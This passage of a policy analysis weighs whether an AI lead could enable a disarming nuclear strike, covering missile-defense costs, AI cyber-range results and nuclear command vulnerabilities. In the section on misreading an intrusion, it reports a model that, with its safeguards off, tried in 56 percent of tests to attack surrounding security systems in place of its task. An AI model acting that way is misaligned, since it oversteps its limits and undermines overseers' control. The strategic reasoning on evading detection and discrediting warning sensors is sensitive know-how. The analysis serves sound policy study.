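But the 55 percent success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 tests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent, which would put the chance of stopping all 11 warheads between 7 and 97 percent. The tests were also easy. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the testers chose a time when sunlight would make the target bright against a dark background.

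The more dangerous assumption is that shots succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 55 percent reflects a 60 percent chance of identifying a warhead and about a 92 percent chance of hitting it once identified. Extra shots make up for misses but not for failed identification, so four shots raise the chance of stopping a warhead only to 60 percent. If a decoy that fools the system once fools it for every warhead in the attack, the system stops all 11 warheads in 60 percent of attacks and none in the other 40 percent. The chance of complete success hardly changes from the earlier 63 percent, but the average number of warheads that land rises from about 0.5 to 4.4.

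### Why most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place

A satellite in low orbit cannot stay over a launch site, so at any moment most of a constellation is over other parts of the world. An interceptor that could fly 600 km in the time available would cover about 1.1 million of the Earth's 510 million square km, so keeping one in range of every point would take at least 450 interceptors.

The number of interceptors needed depends heavily on how long the missile burns. For an older North Korean missile, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15, the American Physical Society panel estimates that the defense has about 195 seconds between knowing enough to fire and the last moment when a hit would protect the whole country. The newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns faster, leaving about 100 seconds. With half the time, an interceptor can fly half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the defense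 needs about four times as many. The panel's more detailed estimates show the same ratio.

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One slow-burning missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten slow-burning missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One fast-burning missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten fast-burning missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum figures, since they allow one interceptor for each missile and leave Alaska and the northern edge of the country undefended.

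The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, reached a similar figure in May 2026. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO assumed an attack by ten missiles from a regional power such as North Korea, with two shots at each. The defense would need 20 interceptors within reach, and therefore 7,800 in orbit. That is 390 per shot, close to the panel's 400 for a slow-burning missile. If the attacker used fast-burning missiles and the panel's figure of 1,600 applied, the same constellation would get one shot at each of about five missiles.

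### Golden Dome's cost and progress

Golden Dome is the shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the United States against all missile attacks, including Russian and Chinese ones. He said it would cost $175 billion, and the Pentagon now says $185 billion. The Pentagon had not published its design, so the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a system that would roughly meet the order's requirements, which came to about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

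Orbiting interceptors account for $743 billion of the system's estimated cost. Each satellite would cost $22 million on average and last about five years before air resistance pulled it down, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites. They could engage ten missiles at once, which works out to $74 billion per missile. CBO also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they have now.

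Lower launch prices have reduced the estimated cost of an orbiting layer of interceptors, but further reductions would save little. Older studies put the layer's cost at between $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors and $831 billion for 2,000, according to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). When CBO updated its figures in 2025 for lower launch prices, the most expensive option fell from $831 billion to $542 billion, ExecutiveGov reported. In the 2026 estimate, launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the layer's cost.

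The Golden Dome program has narrowed its first goal. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing equipment. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that this stage would defend against a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, using technology that is not ready yet, is due in 2035.

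No country has yet deployed orbiting interceptors, and the final Golden Dome system may not include them. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that they might be too expensive, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). That month the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies to develop prototypes, for which it has $3.2 billion. By December it had dropped five firms from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from work on the software that would control the satellites, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet citing Bloomberg.

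Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. The program's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with funds already committed, despite a stopgap federal budget (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). A former Pentagon official quoted in Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) doubted that the program would survive a change of president.

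The head of the Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, is more optimistic. He told an interviewer in 2025 that there were many technical challenges but that he was "pretty convinced" the American space industry could solve them.

### Could AI reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

Pimpale's case for missile defense depends on the cost of interceptors relative to missiles. If a missile costs a rival $1 million and stopping it takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender spends $10 for every dollar the rival spends. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents. Pimpale argues that this could happen because much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from office work, which a state with an AI lead could automate before its rivals.

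Pimpale's own evidence suggests that a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects them to fall somewhat, because production also involves engineers and overpriced parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost a few thousand. But cheaper design would not by itself make welding, fuel or launch operations cheap.

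The ratio also depends on how many interceptors the defender must buy for each missile. In the table, each missile costs $1 million, as in Pimpale, and carries one warhead, and decoys cost nothing.

| Defense | Interceptors bought per missile | Spent per dollar of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million interceptor, one shot | 1 | $10 |
| $100,000 interceptor, one shot | 1 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 interceptor, four shots | 4 | $0.40 |
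| The same, with three convincing decoys | 16 | $1.60 |
| In orbit at $200,000 each, using CBO's numbers | 780 | $156 |

Even at Pimpale's price, three good decoys are enough to give the rival back the advantage. The orbiting layer does much worse because the defender must also pay for all the satellites that are out of position. The last row applies to missiles launched together from one area. Missiles launched from widely separated places would face different satellites, so the defender would not need 780 more satellites for each missile.

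Pimpale proposes 100,000 orbiting interceptors for about $20 billion. Each would weigh 1,000 kg and cost $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch. By the panel's figure for fast-burning missiles, that many interceptors would allow one shot at each of about 60 missiles launched at once.

The interceptor price is the weak point, since it is 110 times lower than CBO's. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, the orbiting interceptor planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative, of about $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. He assumes that AI and mass production would reduce this roughly tenfold. But the United States never built Brilliant Pebbles, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. The same tenfold reduction applied to CBO's $22 million gives $2.2 million each, or $220 billion for a constellation that the owner would have to replace every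 five years. A superpower could afford that, but the cost would no longer be trivial.

Launch capacity probably would not stop the project. The constellation would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes would need 1,000 flights to launch it, plus 200 flights a year for replacements. But the satellites might be heavier than Pimpale thinks. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, from defensehub, gives a secondhand summary of a study in which a realistic interceptor satellite weighs several thousand kilograms, mostly because of the fuel it needs to change course quickly. If each satellite weighed 3,000 kg, the number of flights would triple.

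Manufacturing looks harder. Pimpale says SpaceX has about 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, and factories would have to build ten times that many, each with a powerful rocket and a precise heat sensor. He concedes that AI could not easily make the optics and semiconductors cheaper.

His second plan uses ground-based interceptors, which he thinks could cost $3 million each instead of today's $70 million. Silos now cost about $21 million each, and he expects to save little on them because most of the work is manual. He would therefore keep several interceptors together in one battery. CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* estimated that 40 more interceptors with silos would cost about $5 billion, or $125 million each.

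Pimpale suggests hundreds of these cheap interceptors, each carrying tens of kill vehicles, and thinks they could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If there were 300 interceptors with 20 kill vehicles each, the defense could take four shots at each of 1,500 objects. Four convincing decoys for each of the 320 warheads would exceed that limit, since the defense would then face 1,600 objects.

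AI can speed up testing only so much, because a real test needs a real target missile. The United States has tested its present system only 20 times in 25 years, partly because each test costs $200 million to $300 million. Simulations are cheaper, but Pentagon testers have found that the existing ones do not represent enemy countermeasures well enough to measure the system's effectiveness. Better AI could improve the simulations but could not reveal what is inside a rival's decoys. Pimpale accepts that research would eventually have to wait for experiments. The panel thinks an orbiting defense would take a decade or more to design and build, while Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could field everything it needed for a first strike in two to five years.

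A rival could also attack the 7,800 satellites in CBO's constellation. It could destroy the 20 or so within reach of its launch site and fire through the gap before others moved in, which the panel estimates would take about 200 seconds. A larger constellation would make this harder, and so would a first strike that had already destroyed the rival's anti-satellite weapons.

### What software could improve soon

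Better software could help most with tracking. The American Physical Society panel says that machine learning might let the defense estimate a missile's path sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. If an earlier estimate gave interceptors 110 seconds instead of 100 to reach a fast-burning missile, the constellation could shrink from 1,600 interceptors to about 1,300.

Letting software decide whether to fire would save more interceptors. The panel estimates that defending against one fast-burning missile requires 3,600 interceptors if the defense takes 30 seconds to decide, and 1,600 if it fires without that delay. But a false alarm could then send interceptors toward a nuclear-armed country without a human checking first. Even correctly firing at a North Korean missile could drop debris on China or Russia.

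Discrimination would improve more slowly. AI could compare radar and infrared data on each object and detect that one balloon tumbles differently from the rest. Pimpale thinks the kill vehicles have a lot of room for improvement because they date from the 1990s and depend heavily on software. But, as with submarine tracking, software cannot recover information the sensors never recorded, and collecting more would require new radars, satellites and a new kill vehicle. The Pentagon expects the next interceptor, which should communicate better, to enter service in 2028. It plans to buy 31, including ten for testing, at more than half a billion dollars each.

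Pimpale also revives a 1980s idea of using a laser pulse to push each object in the cloud of warheads and decoys. The pulse would slightly change the course of a balloon but not of a heavy warhead, so the defense could tell them apart. This requires powerful lasers in the right place, which no country has deployed.

An AI lead of a few months could improve the software that controls existing radars and interceptors, but it could not by itself increase the number of interceptors from 44 to thousands.

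### Defense after a first strike

A modest missile shield is far more useful if its owner strikes first. Suppose it can reliably stop 20 warheads and the rival has 200. If the rival fires all of them, 180 land and the shield makes little difference. If the leader first destroys 95 percent of them, ten remain and the shield can stop them all.

The shield also lets the strike be less thorough. In the earlier example, an attacker with no defense needed about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons to have a 90 percent chance of escaping retaliation. If its shield can stop any five survivors, it needs only a 98.4 percent chance of destroying each weapon. If the shield can stop 20, it needs about 92 percent.

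The cost-exchange ratio also matters much less once a war has begun, because the rival has no time to buy more missiles. The ratio helps the rival only if it notices the shield early enough to respond, so a state can reasonably fear a defense that could never stop its whole arsenal. The American Physical Society panel noted that the United States was on course to have far more interceptors, including those on ships, than China would have missiles left after an American first strike. The ship-based interceptors have hit a target of intercontinental range only once, in a 2020 test under favorable conditions, but Chinese planners cannot assume that they will fail.

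A submarine that the attacker missed is the hardest case for the attacker, because it could launch 20 missiles from one spot, and an orbiting defense is weakest against missiles launched close together. Pimpale says that a submarine can fire about one missile a minute. About four would therefore leave in the 200 seconds before fresh interceptors arrived overhead, so by the panel's figures about 6,400 satellites could take one shot at each missile. If 55 percent of those shots succeeded, nine of the 20 missiles would still get through, carrying around 40 warheads if they were armed like American ones. A submarine would get more missiles through if it fired faster, or if it fired from the Arctic, where Russia keeps part of its fleet, because satellites in orbits meant to cover North Korea would never pass over the Arctic.

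## Tests of AI hacking and studies of nuclear command systems

An attacker that could not destroy or intercept all of a rival's nuclear weapons might still block the order to fire them by hacking the rival's command and control systems. A lead of a few months in AI could matter soonest in this kind of attack. AI has improved at hacking very quickly, but researchers publish results only for simulated networks and commercial products. Real nuclear command networks are secret.

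### How quickly AI hacking has improved

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version did better in May and also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems.

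| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
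| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI cannot tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the new models solve nearly all of them.

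In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

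AISI published its hardest test, Zero Energy, on December 1. Designers had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one had stronger security and no planted route. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

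GPT-6 Astra solved the range every time, though its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it. A modest lead in AI capability can therefore turn certain failure against a particular network into reliable success.

### Breaking in without being caught

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

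AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' ability to break in, since a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But the test did not measure how well a model hides from people looking for it.

One test that did measure how well models evade detection found almost no progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 52 percent on tasks that required evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found a larger improvement on challenges involving real software and hardware, where Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks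 on fully hardened targets.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical classification, which is about hardened targets, but "hardened" probably covers a wide range. A modern web browser is well protected, but anyone can download a copy and attack it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a nuclear command network.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders on two simulated networks, one corporate and one military. The defenders had 30 minutes to prepare. The attackers compromised the company network in all ten runs and the military network in none. In eight of the company runs, they took over the defenders' own security software and used it against them.

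The military result is encouraging for defenders, but the evidence is thin. The attackers used Claude Opus 4.6, which is much weaker than Astra, and each run lasted about six hours. In earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military network of this kind, though only four to take over a company network. Balassone and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that makes AI security tools, say that longer runs would have changed nothing because the attackers had run out of approaches to try. With a stronger model, longer runs might have made a difference.

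### What an attacker would find in a nuclear network

Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, said that a successful attack on American command systems could cut leaders off from their forces, prevent a warning of a real attack, or produce a false warning. He was speaking in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Kuo, 2021), an interview about his book of the same name.

Nuclear command systems differ greatly from office networks. Some have no connection to the internet, so an attacker needs another way in, such as an insider or a component tampered with before delivery. Some are old and custom-built. The US Air Force stored data for one of its launch-order systems on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Learning from millions of examples of ordinary software gives an AI model an advantage in attacking that software, but it would have far fewer examples of nuclear command systems to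 learn from.

Old equipment is not necessarily safe, since its designers may never have expected a skilled hacker. Lin cites a US government audit of weapons under development, including some nuclear systems, in which testers with fairly simple tools took control and mostly went undetected. Zero Energy may also be more like a military network than it first appears. All its equipment was on the owner's premises, which Help Net Security notes is unusual for a company today but is normal for secret networks.

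Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) warns that parts of the American nuclear modernization program will probably increase cyber risk, and that officials may have to give up some capabilities they want to limit that risk. New systems rely on more software from more suppliers, which gives attackers more places to tamper with components. Experts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, have urged the government to put digital security and reliability first in any system that supports deterrence.

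Winter-Levy and Lalwani count more than 150 systems in American nuclear command and control. Having so many systems gives a spy more possible ways in, but it may not help an attacker block a launch order. If each of 150 systems had a 2 percent chance of containing a usable way in, the chance that at least one did would be 95 percent. But a state sends its launch orders by several routes, including radio, satellite, landline and aircraft, and the attacker has to block them all. With five independent routes and a 90 percent chance of blocking each, the attacker blocks all five 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, the attacker succeeds 95 percent of the time.

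The routes may not be independent. If all five used the same component, one flaw in it could block them all, and outsiders cannot tell how often routes within the American, Russian or Chinese systems share parts. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) makes the related point that central command posts improve a network's efficiency but also give an enemy a reason to attack them and can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

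### Access that has to last, and an attack with no rehearsal

Lindsay (2019) observes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that states have reasons to break into a rival's command systems, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to support counterforce in war. An attacker that wants to block an order during a war probably has to break in beforehand and keep its access. If it has access to all five routes, and the defender has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering each intrusion, the chance that all five remain hidden after a year is about 5 percent.

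Faster AI could ease this problem. If the attacker could break into all five routes in one day, and the daily risk of discovery stayed the same, it would remain hidden about 99 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour runs make a one-day break-in more plausible than it was a year ago. But a hurried intruder is usually easier to notice, AI has improved little at evasion in the tests, and the attacker may find no way into an isolated network on the chosen day.

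The attacker also cannot practice on the real target. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, reached an isolated nuclear facility, but its makers reportedly first tested it on copies of the centrifuges. It still spread beyond its target, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. A rival's whole command network would be much harder to copy, because it includes people, procedures and backup equipment that the attacker may not know about.

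Even a perfect test record would leave considerable doubt about the true success rate. Twelve successes in 12 runs, as in Zero Energy, are consistent with a rate as low as 78 percent. A company can rerun a failed test, but a state whose attack on an arsenal failed would face retaliation.

Discovery could be dangerous even if the intruder only wanted to spy. Lin points out that hackers break in the same way whether they intend to steal information or do damage, so the victim cannot know which to expect. During a crisis, American leaders who found Chinese or Russian hackers in their command systems might assume the hackers meant to do damage. Lin gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles China might use in a conventional war. If China attacked the satellites to weaken American defenses against the shorter-range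 missiles, Washington might think China was preparing a nuclear strike.

AI agents add two more ways to misread an intrusion. First, an agent that a state sent to spy might exceed its instructions and start interfering. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests that simulated an earlier incident, while Astra never did. Second, AI can disguise who is responsible. Balassone and colleagues had their attackers imitate five known Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups, and concluded that defenders could plausibly mistake them for the real ones. A state that retaliated on such evidence might hit the wrong country.

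### How much a short delay could matter

An attacker that also plans a nuclear strike might need to disable a command network only long enough to delay the order to retaliate until its own warheads arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, while one from a submarine nearby might take 12 minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide. The table lists ten minutes for the decision and round numbers for the other steps.

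| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile from nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Warning reaches the command center | 4 | 4 |
| Leader decides | 10 | 10 |
| Order goes out and missiles launch | 5 | 5 |
| Time to spare | 11 | −7 |

On these assumptions, an 11-minute delay would prevent a country from launching on warning of an intercontinental missile attack. An attacker firing from a nearby submarine would need no delay. Accidents can also cause delays of that length. In October 2010 an equipment fault in Wyoming interrupted normal communication between launch crews and 50 American nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have launched them by other means, and its backup system includes aircraft that can send launch commands to silos.

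The delay helps only against weapons whose locations the attacker knows. A submarine at sea does not have to fire within half an hour, so it can wait until the network recovers. To stop it, the attacker must keep the order from getting through for days or weeks. That might be hard to do by hacking alone, but during the first few minutes of delay, warheads could destroy the command posts and the large radio stations that send messages to submarines. Communications would then depend on aircraft and other backups. This is the most plausible way for a briefly successful cyberattack to have lasting effects.

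An attacker might also cause a delay by making leaders distrust their sensors. This doesn't require touching the missiles or the radios, and the sensors may still work as well as before. Suppose a leader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear attack on a given day. The sensors detect a real attack 99 percent of the time and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, so an alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real. If the leader learns of an intrusion and comes to believe that false alarms happen on one day in 100, the leader's estimate of the chance that the same alarm is real should fall to 9 percent.

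In 1979 a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack, and in 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist. Officers in both countries doubted the alarms and waited for better evidence, which prevented a disaster. An attacker could exploit that caution by causing several false alarms before the real attack. This would be harder if ground radars, which both countries use alongside satellites, were used to confirm warnings, because the attacker would have to discredit two very different kinds of sensor.

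But distrust could also make a leader act sooner. A leader who expects the warning system to fail has a reason to disperse weapons, delegate authority or even fire first. Schneider thinks the cyber attacks that pose the greatest danger of escalation are those that degrade decisions by exploiting trust in data. An attacker who creates this confusion cannot control how the other side's leaders will respond, which is a strong reason not to depend on confusion in a disarming first strike.

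### Retaliation without an order from the capital

Some states have prepared for the loss of central command. Each British prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Each submarine keeps its letter in a safe, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The instructions are secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the choices include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving the decision to the commander. He also reports that commanders check whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air before concluding that Britain has been destroyed.

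Britain's letters of last resort are hard to defeat by hacking because they are on paper and already aboard the submarine. British crews, unlike American crews, also need no code from shore to launch. An attacker could jam every British transmitter and still face the submarine's about 40 warheads, without being able to know whether the letter told the commander to use them.

Russia's Perimeter system relies on technology instead. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on it, described it after the Cold War. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory and contact with the military high command fails, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast orders to the surviving missiles.

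The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. Little else about its present condition is public. According to Yarynich, the bunker crew makes the final decision, although the press often describes Perimeter as a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself. Russia may have changed the system since he described it.

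By these accounts, neither arrangement would respond to a cyber attack alone. If hackers blocked British or Russian orders without a nuclear strike, the government would still exist and could work to restore contact. A nuclear strike by the hackers' government would create the conditions that both arrangements were designed for. So they offer the most protection against hacking combined with a nuclear attack, which a short delay would otherwise favor.

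Perimeter also has weaknesses, because its sensors and receivers are electronic. If every missile uses the same type of receiver, a flaw in it could block both the normal and backup orders. False data might also lead the crew to believe that a nuclear attack had occurred. A state with an AI lead would therefore risk causing the retaliation it was trying to prevent if it interfered with Perimeter.

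China is not known to have an equivalent of either system. Most of its warheads are in storage, so its forces also need orders to move the weapons before they can fire them. Blocking central orders would therefore probably harm China's ability to retaliate more than Britain's or Russia's. China could reduce the danger by giving commanders more authority in a crisis, but delegation carries its own risks.

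### When both sides use AI, and when only one has the best

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their own systems. They also have some advantages, since they can read the original code, inspect the hardware and disconnect whatever looks suspicious. Fixing the flaws is harder than finding them. Haigh advises companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but a military may need months to test a change to a system that must never fail or fire by mistake.

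An attacker could gain little from AI if its rival had an equally capable model that found the same flaws. Suppose a command network has 100 flaws, which models find in order of difficulty. If the rival's AI finds the easiest 80 and the rival repairs them all, an attacker with the same AI finds nothing new. If the attacker's AI can find the easiest 95, it has 15 left to exploit, so the rival may still be badly exposed after repairing most of its flaws.

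A lead from leaving an AI treaty could create that kind of gap. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, an 11-month lead would let the leader's AI complete tasks about five times as long. If it doubles every eight months, the older rate, the tasks would be about 2.6 times as long. Zero Energy shows that the effect of such a gap can be sudden, though neither figure measures the chance of breaking into a nuclear network. Freely available models trail the frontier by only a few months, so a rival might soon be able to search its own systems for flaws with AI as good as the leader had when the treaty ended. The leader could have found and used other flaws by then.

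Balassone's tests of AI attackers against AI defenders suggest that a defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's. The military network held with both defender models tested, one of them a smaller model specialized for security. Two defender models are too few to settle the question, and neither faced an attacker several generations ahead. Still, whether the defenders lost every run or none depended on the network's design.

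The most dependable defenses do not require AI. A state can cut connections between networks, separate nuclear systems from conventional ones, as Lin recommends, and keep paper codes, couriers and simple radios as backups. A 12-month notice period would give a rival time to set these up and practice with them. These defenses slow a state's response. Submarines at sea and dispersed missile trucks can usually wait for an order that arrives by a slower route, but missiles in silos may have only minutes.

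## Observed behavior and experiments: how states respond when arsenals look vulnerable

A state that could protect its arsenal might still act too late or choose a dangerous method. No government has yet faced a rival with a large AI lead. But China and Russia have long worried about American first strikes and missile defenses, and the weapons they have built in recent years are the closest available evidence of how they would react to such a lead.

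### China's silos and warheads

In March 2020 China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 320 silos in these fields and 30 new ones in the mountains. They describe the silos and new bases for mobile missiles as the largest expansion ever of the Chinese arsenal.

The Pentagon's latest annual report, from December 2025, puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, up from the low 200s in 2020, and projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. But growth seems to have slowed. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, the Stockholm institute estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. To get from 620 to 1,000 by 2030, China would need to add 76 to 95 a year. American agencies have also overestimated the growth of China's arsenal before.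 In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, a number China has still not reached.

Even China's current warhead total is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can account for 620 warheads only by assuming that it has already made as many as 160 for the new silos.

Fear of a disarming first strike probably explains part of the buildup. The silo fields are deeper inland than nearly all of China's other bases for intercontinental missiles, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. They also give an attacker many more targets. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. But Kristensen and colleagues think China had several other motives, including American missile defense, improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals, and national prestige.

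China has not behaved like a state that expects a surprise attack. It still keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work well enough for a launch, and satellite images that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos, probably for repairs. Xi Jinping has also purged the commanders of the missile force, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would hand nuclear warheads to the military in normal times. He seems at least as worried about his own officers as about a surprise American attack.

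China's interest in launch on warning is better evidence of fear, because launch on warning is useful mainly to a state that expects an attack on its missiles. The Pentagon thinks China intends to adopt this option, and cites the silos, which hold missiles that can launch quickly, probably five early-warning satellites, and exercises. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion was told that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. Standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot.

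It is unclear whether that battalion had a nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues argue that China may only want to be able to disperse and fire quickly during a crisis. *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds growing Chinese interest in launch on warning but no change in China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

### Russia's new weapons, Golden Dome and New START

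In November 2015, Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide of a giant nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, explain the drone as a response to American counterforce and missile defense, which Russia could not match. A small reactor would drive it across the ocean to an American coast, and it would steer itself because radio signals would not reach it underwater.

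The drone's design supports that explanation. The slide gave a range of up to 10,000 km, which would take four days to cover at about 100 km an hour. That is much too slow for a surprise attack but fast enough for retaliation.

Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is meant to fly far enough to go around American defenses. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented it and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, as answers to America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in October 2025 Russia announced successful tests of both. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also lists hypersonic glide vehicles and a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among the Russian systems designed to get past missile defenses.

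Russia does not need any of these weapons to defeat America's present interceptors, which would stop only a minority of its warheads even after an American first strike. So Russia is either preparing for much better defenses, as it did in the 1980s, or building them for other reasons. Its weapons designers want work, as they did then, and a televised weapon is also useful for intimidation.

In May 2025 the Russian and Chinese governments called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing in a joint statement. They objected to its orbiting interceptors and to plans for destroying missiles before launch, a form of counterforce. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it America's own business and a reason to resume arms control talks. These statements show what the two governments want others to think they fear. Golden Dome cannot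 have prompted Poseidon or the silo fields, which came years earlier.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 during the dispute over Ukraine, and President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Fear of a disarming strike had little to do with the treaty's expiration. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits when its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia says any new agreement should also cover Britain and France.

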